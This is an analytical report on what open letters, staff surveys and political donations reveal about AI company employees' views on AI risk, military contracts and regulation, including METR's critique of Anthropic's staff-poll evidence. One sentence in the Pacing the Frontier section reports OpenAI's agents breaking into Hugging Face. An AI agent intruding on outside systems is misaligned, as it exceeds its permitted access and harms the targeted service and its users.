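People who sign an open letter usually hope to keep their jobs, so their signatures are evidence about current staff, who don't appear in a list of departures. But signing takes only a minute, and the meaning of a signature depends heavily on what the letter asked for and whether the signer's boss had also signed.

### Two letters from 2024

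Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 13 signers of the June 2024 Right to Warn letter, eleven of them current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. They wanted AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks and to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer complained that the group gave few details of what had gone wrong, but the signers' main point was that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline.

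That September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote to California's governor in support of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, so their employees contradicted them by signing. Anthropic had said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so its employees went only a little further than their chief executive. The signatories therefore included both open dissenters and people who nearly agreed with their company. The governor vetoed the bill.

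### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and employees of both companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. The organizers, who had no ties to any AI company, verified signers' employment but let them stay anonymous. The signers argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Kuran thought that dissenters kept quiet because they didn't know how many others agreed with them, and the letter was meant to help employees learn where others stood, both in their own company and at its rival.

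Press reports differ on the number of signatures, mostly because the total rose quickly. By Thursday evening the letter had more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Lee (2026) gives 176 and 47 for Friday. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* then counted more than 450 in all, about half anonymous. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI for Saturday. The total was nearly 900 by March 10 and later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Lee also writes that former employees could sign, while Engadget describes every signer as a verified current employee.

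If all the signers were current staff, Saturday's 573 Google signers were about 0.3% of the company's 187,000 employees (Lee's figure for mid-2025). OpenAI's 93 were about 2% of the 4,500 people it employed in March, a share roughly seven times as large as Google's.

On the day of the deadline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed "all lawful use" of its models. Altman later apologized for the deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The backlash before his apology included staff dissent, customer boycotts and Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from a senior role (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Outsiders can't tell how much the letter contributed to his apology.

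### A petition to Jeff Dean and a brief to the court

Google employees also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already criticized mass surveillance in public. They asked him to help stop any deal that crossed the same red lines. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* relays a New York Times report that more than 100 people signed. Turner (2026), the DeepMind scientist who organized the petition and resigned over Google's Pentagon contract, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 people signed within a day or two. Both figures could be right, since reporters may have seen the list before it was complete.

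Turner sought signers by privately contacting colleagues who had added a heart to his internal post. The post had about 125 hearts, and the petition soon had twice as many signatures. The two groups may not have overlapped completely, but the difference is a reason to treat emoji reactions on internal channels as an underestimate of sympathy.

On March 9, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic. Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers, including Dean, acted in a personal capacity. They warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. Altman didn't sign, but he publicly criticized the government's decision, according to Newswav's *OpenAI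 and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*.

Turner urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, but they didn't. Microsoft (2026) filed one in its own name, which committed the company but didn't show what its employees thought. About 30 people gave their views in the staff brief, which didn't commit Google or OpenAI.

The brief may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. Turner quotes a March 18 New York Times report in which a former official said that Google employees' participation had added to some officials' worries that the company might sign a contract and then back out under staff pressure, as it had in 2018.

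### Google signs anyway

On April 27, more than 560 Google employees sent a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that two fifths of them worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business. About two thirds gave their names, and more than 18 were senior staff.

The signatories went beyond February's red lines and asked Google to reject all classified work, because the company would have no way to know about harmful uses or stop them. An engineer who accepted the military using Gemini for classified logistics planning could have signed "We Will Not Be Divided" but not this letter.

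Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement let the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The parties wrote that the system "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google gave up any right to veto lawful uses. Lawyers and researchers who spoke to Nolan thought these terms were weaker than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

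Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson also said the company believed that AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). The February signers could have accepted almost all of the spokesperson's statement. They disagreed with Google about whether to put the principle in an enforceable contract, which the statement didn't mention.

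By May 4 the letter had about a thousand signatures, so several hundred people signed after Google made the deal. They could no longer prevent it, but one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees might still get leadership to be more open about such contracts.

One organizer told the Financial Times that there was "almost total consensus" against the military programme inside DeepMind. The signatures can't establish that, because only about two fifths of the 560, or roughly 225, came from DeepMind, which employs several thousand people. They don't disprove it either, because the researcher who spoke to Nolan said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter and that many didn't know about the deal.

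In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The lower signature count in 2026 is weak evidence that fewer employees objected. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. She also thought layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. And in 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

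Google had also turned down some military work before any of these letters. On February 11 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. The review apparently had a greater effect than a thousand staff signatures, and the public learned of it only from leaked records.

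### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had the most signatures of the 2026 letters, and its signers asked the least of their employers. Employees of several AI companies published it on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it. The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down, or say when anyone should use the tools.

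The signatures again came in quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on GitHub on the first day, has 1,134 signers. An early snapshot of the site shows 1,171, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 for August 2. Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394, up from 330 on the first day.

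The table compares the number of first-day signatures with each company's headcount. Google's headcount is from mid-2025, Meta's is from the end of 2025 and OpenAI's is from March 2026. The range for Anthropic is an assumption.

| Company | Signers on July 28 | Anonymous signers | Employees | Signers as a share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% | 2,500 to 5,000 (assumed) | 11% to 21% |
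| OpenAI | 330 | 18% | 4,500 | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 35% | 187,000 | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 18% | 79,000 | 0.08% |

OpenAI's percentage is uncertain too, because the company was hiring quickly. If it had 6,000 employees by the end of July, its 330 signers would have been 5.5% of the staff. The later count of 394 signers would be 8.8% of the March headcount, or 6.6% of 6,000.

Comparing signers with the whole workforce makes little sense at Google, where most employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. The companies don't publish how many researchers they employ. As a rough illustration, suppose that four fifths of each company's signers do AI research, and that OpenAI has 1,350 research staff and Google 6,000. The share of researchers who signed would then be about 20% at OpenAI and 2.5% at Google. Dividing all the signers by the research staff would overstate the share, because the list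 also includes recruiters and account executives at Anthropic and a lawyer at OpenAI.

Anonymity is an imperfect measure of how much signers fear their employers. Google's signers hid their names most often, which is consistent with fear, since The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having officially endorsed the letter. More than 1,000 Amazon employees also left their names off a letter they published in late 2025 criticizing their company's approach to AI, according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025). But Meta's signers hid their names less often than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed and Meta's was publicly arguing for the opposite position. The most nervous people at Meta may not have signed at all. Some people also stay anonymous to avoid harassment or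 publicity, regardless of their employer's views.

### Three chief executives

Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company endorsed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with the official position. The 533 signatures are good evidence that this position had real support among staff, but they don't show whether any signers wanted Anthropic to slow down on its own.

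OpenAI also endorsed the statement, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed it. Sam Altman was not on the first day's list of signatories. His absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because he said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He may have thought a chief executive shouldn't sign an employees' letter, although Amodei signed, or wanted to keep some distance from whatever the signers did next.

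OpenAI had another reason to be careful about what it endorsed, because it also signed a rival letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which supports models that anyone can download and modify. Willison counts 235 companies behind that letter, with Anthropic conspicuously missing. A company can consistently support both texts, but pacing becomes harder once powerful models are available to everyone. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to take both sides of the argument.

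Two leaders at Meta took different public positions on the same day. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and added that AI was progressing at a rate "our society might not be ready for". Mark Zuckerberg published an essay that presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. He also told the New York Times that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

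The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone could want everyone to have powerful AI and also want governments to be able to slow its development in an emergency. But Zhao expected "unprecedented social and safety risks" from systems that were very close, and it is hard to imagine Zuckerberg signing that sentence on the day he complained about doom. The contrast is strong evidence that Meta's leaders differed in how worried they were, or at least in how worried they were willing to sound, but it shows almost nothing about the rest of the staff. Many of the 62 Meta signers who gave a job title worked on safety, security or risk evaluation, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues.

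### What a signature measures

If people sign only letters they agree with, a letter has at least as many supporters as signatures. It can have far more, depending on how the employer is likely to react. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees support a letter. If the company's leaders have signed it, 160 of the supporters sign, along with 30 other employees who want to please the boss. If the leaders oppose it, only 32 supporters sign and nobody else does.

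| | Leaders sign the letter | Leaders oppose the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who sign | 160 | 32 |
| Other employees who sign | 30 | 0 |
| Total signatures | 190 | 32 |
| Signers who really support the letter | 84% | 100% |

Staff opinion is the same in both columns, yet the first letter gets about six times as many signatures. The 32 signatures against the leaders are also stronger evidence of conviction, because signing that letter is riskier. Even in the first column, the 190 signatures are well below the 400 real supporters, so the count still gives a minimum for support. That minimum becomes unreliable only when pressure is so strong that many people who disagree sign anyway, which is the worry about OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023.

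In February, 93 OpenAI employees asked the company to refuse the Pentagon's demands. In July, 330 signed a statement within a day, and the company had helped to word it. At Google, however, signatures fell from 573 in February to 191 in July. Google's employees may have cared more about weapons and surveillance than about automated AI research, or the July organizers may have reached fewer of them. The employer's attitude matters, but comparing two letters on different subjects can't isolate its effect.

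Critics and leaders of the same organizations signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a signature can't be counted as a vote against the signer's company. Jacob Coxon signed while he was at Anthropic, six weeks before he resigned in protest, and Amodei signed too. At OpenAI, the signers included David Robinson and the three dismissed safety researchers, as well as Pachocki and Chen.

The wording was broad enough that people who wanted quite different things could sign. By the end of the first day, 70 signers had added comments, which the site marks as personal and not necessarily any company's view. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace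 AI could "do more harm than good", but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

Signers also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and asked for binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. One OpenAI signer insisted that the United States keep its lead over China, while a Google signer pointed to Chinese interest in working together on safety.

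The signers all agree that the tools should exist, so The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* goes a little too far in concluding from these comments that they don't agree with each other. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert, overstated their agreement when he said of the many signers he had talked to that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Clyde and Carroll seem to want something close to one. Wildeford may be right about most signers, but neither his conversations nor the 70 comments are a random sample. Only five of the comments came from anonymous signers, who made up almost a quarter of the list and may have had the most awkward things to say.

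Outside critics suspected the companies' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that AI companies could "just stop" if they were so worried, and others thought established firms wanted rules to keep out competitors. These objections have some force against a chief executive who controls his company's pace, but much less against a research engineer.

The views of employees who didn't sign are even harder to interpret. About 4,200 people at OpenAI had not signed by the end of the first day, if the headcount was the same as in March. Some may have opposed any attempt to slow AI, and others may have wanted an immediate pause and thought the statement was too weak. Many had probably not read it yet. The organizers collected only signatures in favour, so there is no count of the people who read the statement and rejected it.

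## Staff surveys and political donations

Unlike an open letter, a survey lets people record disagreement. An anonymous survey can also reach employees who would never sign anything or talk to a reporter. Political donations can come from such employees too, though US election filings name anyone who gives more than $200.

### Two early surveys

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's researchers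 and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres passed the questions on to colleagues.

Forty-four people (about 38%) replied. Their answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, with a median of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would put a risk much like the one in the first question above 10%. Of the 19 researchers who replied and named one of those employers, 11 (58%) put it above 10%. Although he worked in the field, Bensinger seems to have overestimated how many of his peers were that worried.

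The survey shows much less about particular employers. Only 27 respondents named theirs. None of them named DeepMind, though some of the 17 who didn't name an employer may have worked there. The number of people asked at OpenAI was a guess, because the contact there posted the survey in an 85-person Slack channel and told people to reply only if they fitted the description.

Respondents also read the questions differently. One answered 50% to the second question but added that on a narrower reading the figure would be more like 15%. Two colleagues with the same opinions could therefore have given very different answers.

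Conjecture (2023), a London AI safety company, published a poll of its staff. It asked for the probability that an inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A second question added other causes, such as deliberate misuse. Twenty-three employees took part, and the median answers were 70% and 80%. Nobody gave an answer below 10% on either question, and three people gave answers above 90% on the second. Eighteen also estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, mostly choosing 2030 or 2035. Conjecture warned that a public forecast of 2031 had probably influenced these estimates.

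Conjecture's median probability for loss of control was more than twice the 30% that Bensinger found. One would expect the reverse, because Bensinger's questions covered any future that fell drastically short of its potential, which is broader than extinction or permanent disempowerment. Worried people may have chosen to work at Conjecture, or opinion may have shifted after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Conjecture didn't report how many employees it asked, so its 23 replies could have come from nearly the whole staff or only from the most interested employees.

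### What the missing replies can hide

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they support its position on a bill. Forty answer, and 30 of them say yes. The company could truthfully announce that 75% of respondents agree. But support among all 100 employees could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on the views of the 60 who didn't answer.

If a share r of the staff reply and a share a of those agree, support among all staff lies between r × a and r × a + (1 − r). The width of that range is 1 − r, the share who didn't reply. Asking more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger share of them answer.

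| Response rate, with 75% of respondents agreeing | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 90% |
| 60% | 45% | 85% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 95% | 71% | 76% |

At this level of agreement, a company can be certain of majority support only if more than two thirds of its staff reply.

The extremes are unlikely, and outside information can narrow the range. If between 50% and 80% of the employees who didn't reply agreed, support in the first row would be between 60% and 78%. But that assumption would need evidence from outside the survey replies.

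Bensinger's median of 20% on the first question means that at least 22 of his 44 respondents gave an answer of 20% or more. If exactly 22 did, the share of everyone he asked who would give such an answer could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. He checked whether his colleagues at MIRI were heavily overrepresented. They weren't, making up about 15% of the people asked and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. But that check can't show whether worried people within each organization were more likely to reply than unworried people. He noticed that respondents with high estimates left many more comments, which hints that they were keener to take part.

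A slightly earlier survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had a higher response rate. In August 2020, 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers replied (56%). But the organizations the survey lists are nonprofits and academic centres, not the companies that build frontier models.

Nobody seems to have published a recent survey of staff at the leading AI companies that covers their views on risk, policy or their employer's conduct and states how many people were asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about why they disagree, which is a different subject. The surveys from 2020 to 2023 are out of date, since most of OpenAI's current employees joined later.

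Survey data is also lacking on whether employees trust internal channels for reporting danger. A survey on this would be unusually useful because it could ask employees whether they had ever kept a serious concern to themselves. Outsiders could then estimate how likely a dissenter is to speak up.

### How 16 answers became one finding

Anthropic publishes small polls of its staff on a narrower question, whether a new model could replace one of its entry-level researchers. The polls appear in its system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and test results that accompany a release. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section headed "Internal model use survey". The poll on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, is the best documented because METR examined it in the spring of 2026.

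Claude had begun to pass most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could do research by itself, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the danger. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company based its judgement mainly on the answers of 16 employees in that poll.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its risk report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the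 threshold.

One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR still considered the published sentence inaccurate. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even the corrected sentence doesn't show how likely respondents thought the model was to reach the threshold. It would have read the same whether fifteen people each put the chance at 1% or at 45%. Anthropic was using the poll to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and a 45% chance of the model reaching the threshold would hardly support that. METR recommended adding an option for "<1% chance" or letting people write in any number.

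Questioning only the employees who gave worrying answers can also bias the result, even if nobody pressures them. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model has reached the threshold. Two of them misread the question and answer no, while two who think it hasn't reached the threshold also misread the question and answer yes. The first count is four, which is correct because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then talks only to the four who answered yes, it corrects two mistakes, misses the other two and ends up with a count of two.

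METR had no reason to think that Anthropic's messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. But it was concerned about the survey form, where employees read at the top that their answers were a main input on ruling a higher danger level in or out. One table had questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months in public use. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report couldn't establish that conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but let it appear without redactions.

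In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote "Yikes" about releasing a model on the basis of a staff survey, though he thought every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic polled 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* it published in April 2026. One of them thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's digest. Readers could learn more from this count than from Anthropic's earlier wording, "none of the participants", because they could see that someone disagreed and that only one of the 18 did.

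### OpenAI employees' donations

Political donations aren't affected by how a survey question is worded, but people with mild opinions rarely give thousands of dollars.

In July 2026, WIRED reported that several current OpenAI employees and a former research manager, David Farhi, had given money to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC opposing the Brockman-backed Leading the Future. According to Fearn, seven current employees gave more than $215,000 in total. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and three colleagues gave $5,000 each. A typical gift was probably about $5,000.

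The total reflects how strongly one donor, Cerón Uribe, felt. He had spent four years on ways to limit AI's harm to society, and he told WIRED he had become concerned that this research would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores's run for Congress, and his known gifts total at least $428,000, a large sum even on an AI researcher's pay. The seven donors make up about 0.16% of OpenAI's staff, so their donations don't show that the concern is widespread there.

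Employees can also donate to Guardrails Alliance while agreeing with OpenAI's official position. Jason Wolfe, one of the $5,000 donors, opposed the company president's political group but had publicly welcomed OpenAI's June post on political advocacy.

Direct gifts to candidates are a better guide to how widespread support is, because the law caps them at $3,500 per donor for each election, so one rich donor can't dominate the total. Pho and Waldron (2026) reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The table combines their figures for two candidates who favour stricter AI rules, Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, with gifts to two super PACs.

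| Donors' employer and recipient | Donors | Total | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to Bores's campaign | 16 | $86,000 | $5,400 |
| OpenAI, to Wiener's campaign | 17 | $93,000 | $5,500 |
| Anthropic, to Bores's campaign | 45 | $254,000 | $5,600 |
| Anthropic, to Wiener's campaign | 34 | $200,000 | $5,900 |
| OpenAI, to Guardrails Alliance | 7 | over $215,000 | over $30,000 |
| Anthropic, to Public First | 6 | $3.15 million | $525,000 |

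The 16 OpenAI employees who gave to Bores were about 0.4% of the company's staff. The 45 at Anthropic were between 0.9% and 1.8%, if it had 2,500 to 5,000 employees. Anthropic's share was clearly higher, but the headline's claim that "OpenAI workers" had ditched their boss's politics applies to a few dozen people at most. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions", and that they had money to give and, presumably, secure jobs.

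Many of the donors' colleagues couldn't have donated, because US law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving to federal campaigns, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. Donors can also like a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI, especially when, like Wiener, he is running where many of them live.

The filings also contain mistakes. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $300,000 in gifts from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. One donor, whose gifts totaled $17,500, was listed under OpenAI despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. The article also found that many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on safety, so they were probably more worried about AI than the average employee.

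### Gifts on the other side

Brockman is the only OpenAI employee listed as a donor to Leading the Future in an early snapshot of the filings in Transformer's election database. He gave $12.5 million.

The donations are weak evidence that hardly anyone at OpenAI agrees with him, because a researcher who did would have little reason to donate. A $5,000 gift would have added less than 0.01% to the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had received by the end of June, but 0.7% to the roughly $742,000 that Guardrails Alliance had received. Small donors therefore have a better reason to support the side with less money, even if opinion in the company is evenly divided.

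Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who introduced an AI security bill that Mission Local describes as favouring regulation. Altman and OpenAI's president therefore supported politicians with rather different approaches to AI. But senators deal with many subjects, so the gift is only weak evidence that Altman had AI in mind.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and its employees have donated to the same side. Transformer's database records $40 million from the company to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, and $5.29 million in political donations from individual employees. Six people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, gave at least 78% of the employee total. Amodei's $1 million and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, whose listed job was "Member of Technical Staff", went to Public First, the nonprofit's affiliated super PAC.

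Like the Anthropic signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, these gifts show that the official position has committed supporters among the staff. They can't show how many employees disagree with it, because an employee who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger can choose not to donate. Mission Local's description of workers and executives "walking in lockstep" fits the donors, but there is no evidence either way about employees who didn't donate.

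Anthropic also has a political committee, AnthroPAC, which employees fund with up to $5,000 each. It had raised $360,074 through 384 contributions, though from fewer than 384 people, since many gave in instalments. The total is weak evidence of employees' views on AI policy because donors were trusting their employer to choose the candidates. Transformer reported in May that the committee hadn't yet chosen any and would probably support both parties.

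Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to Mission Local, and one software engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of that to Public First. She and the six Anthropic donors gave the super PAC about $3.4 million, as much as it raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

### Does concern rise with seniority?

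Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported Samuel Marks's remark that more senior people at AI developers are more concerned, but gave no figures. If he is right, a company's ordinary employees are less alarmed than the leaders who write its warnings, and a survey of all staff would show less concern than the official statements do.

Testing this would require answers to the same question from people of different ranks at several companies, and no such data seem to be public. Bensinger recorded respondents' fields and employers but not their rank, and Conjecture didn't break down its 23 replies by seniority.

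Donations are an imperfect substitute. Transformer found that senior people at Anthropic had given large sums to several campaigns, but senior people also have more money. The database lists two Anthropic co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, as giving $5,000 each to AnthroPAC. That is a tiny fraction of what Lofgren gave, but it doesn't mean they worry less than he does. Job titles in the filings are also unreliable. Jan Leike, Shauna Kravec and Nicholas Joseph are each listed as an ordinary member of technical staff for one gift and as a manager for another. At OpenAI, the most senior large donor funded the group that fights stricter rules.

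Even a clear gap between senior and junior staff might not be caused by rank. Suppose 80% of a company's early recruits are very worried about AI, compared with 40% of later ones, and promotion changes nobody's mind. If early recruits make up 80% of the senior staff and 20% of the junior staff, then 72% of senior people are very worried, compared with 48% of junior people. Marks's remark would be accurate, but the gap would come from whom the company hired in its first years, not from anything senior people learn in their position.

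A survey could separate the two by asking for both rank and year of hire, but the categories would have to be broad. Anthropic has only seven co-founders, and they would be unlikely to feel anonymous if their answers were reported as a separate group.

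## How AI safety organizations handle disagreement in what they publish

AI safety nonprofits often criticize companies' public statements and also publish their own. Outsiders usually know even less about what the nonprofits' staff think than about what company staff think. Some nonprofits defend one position as an organization, while others leave opinions to individual authors or publish mainly measurements. The Center for AI Safety also organizes short statements for people outside the organization to sign.

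### MIRI's firm position and its footnotes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has one of the firmest institutional positions in the field. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI writes that it wants to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. For its first communications hires, it wanted excellent writers who kept to valid arguments and were "aligned with MIRI's perspective". A campaign can reasonably hire people who believe in it, but when an employer selects for agreement, its employees' agreement is little evidence that the position is right.

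MIRI openly says that the views of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky get a large weight in its strategy. In *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*, it explains that it made him chair of the board to reflect this "de facto reality".

MIRI has also published an objection alongside the decision it concerned. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought it could contribute most through research. She also thought that persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

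In another footnote, Bourgon reported a poll of most of MIRI's researchers. Their median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, though one person answered 52. MIRI also printed a named employee's objection beside its decision, which none of the AI companies' position statements discussed so far does. However, Thiergart's objection was about strategy, so it doesn't show that anyone at MIRI doubted the danger.

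On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and readers couldn't tell how much of this was a joke. Rob Bensinger, who had run a 2021 survey of people working on AI risk, clarified MIRI's view with Yudkowsky's approval. He said that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, but denied that everyone on the research team put them below 5%. The five MIRI researchers who answered his survey had given 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% as the probability that AI systems not doing what their deployers intended would drastically reduce the value of the future. Only the last two answers are consistent with chances below 5%, and Bensinger warned that the five respondents might not be typical.

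His reply is unusually precise about whose agreement he meant. Most company statements that begin with "we believe" would be easier to interpret if the writers specified whose views they meant, such as those of a plurality of leaders, weighted by influence.

MIRI also writes that many employees of more diplomatic organizations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version" in public. If so, those organizations' statements would hide what many of their staff believe. But MIRI gives no figures, and people may emphasize their agreement with MIRI when talking to its employees.

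Bensinger's 2021 survey is a partial test. The median answer to the question above was 30%, so at least 22 of the 44 respondents put the danger at 30% or lower, far below the answers of all five respondents from MIRI. So most respondents from other organizations didn't share MIRI's pessimism, even when a MIRI employee asked them. Opinions may have shifted by 2024, but MIRI would need newer evidence to show that.

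The same dispute came up again in 2026, when Bensinger complained of a culture of "soft-pedaling" around Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy. A critic answered that people there did express serious worry, and didn't call the situation hopeless because they didn't think it was. Bensinger replied that he was asking them to make their most visible messages as alarming as the scariest paragraphs in their long essays, not to call the situation hopeless. His complaint is about emphasis, which is harder to settle with a survey.

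When an organization has a strong house view, outsiders can also attribute it to every member. In the online discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a critic summarized MIRI's argument and linked to a paper. A former MIRI researcher replied that the paper represented only himself and his co-author, and that parts of the summary were more confident and specific than his own views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, then asked whether the critic's objections applied to him too. The critic said he didn't group Kokotajlo with MIRI, although Kokotajlo considered his own views similar to MIRI's but less extreme.

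### Epoch AI and the founding of Mechanize

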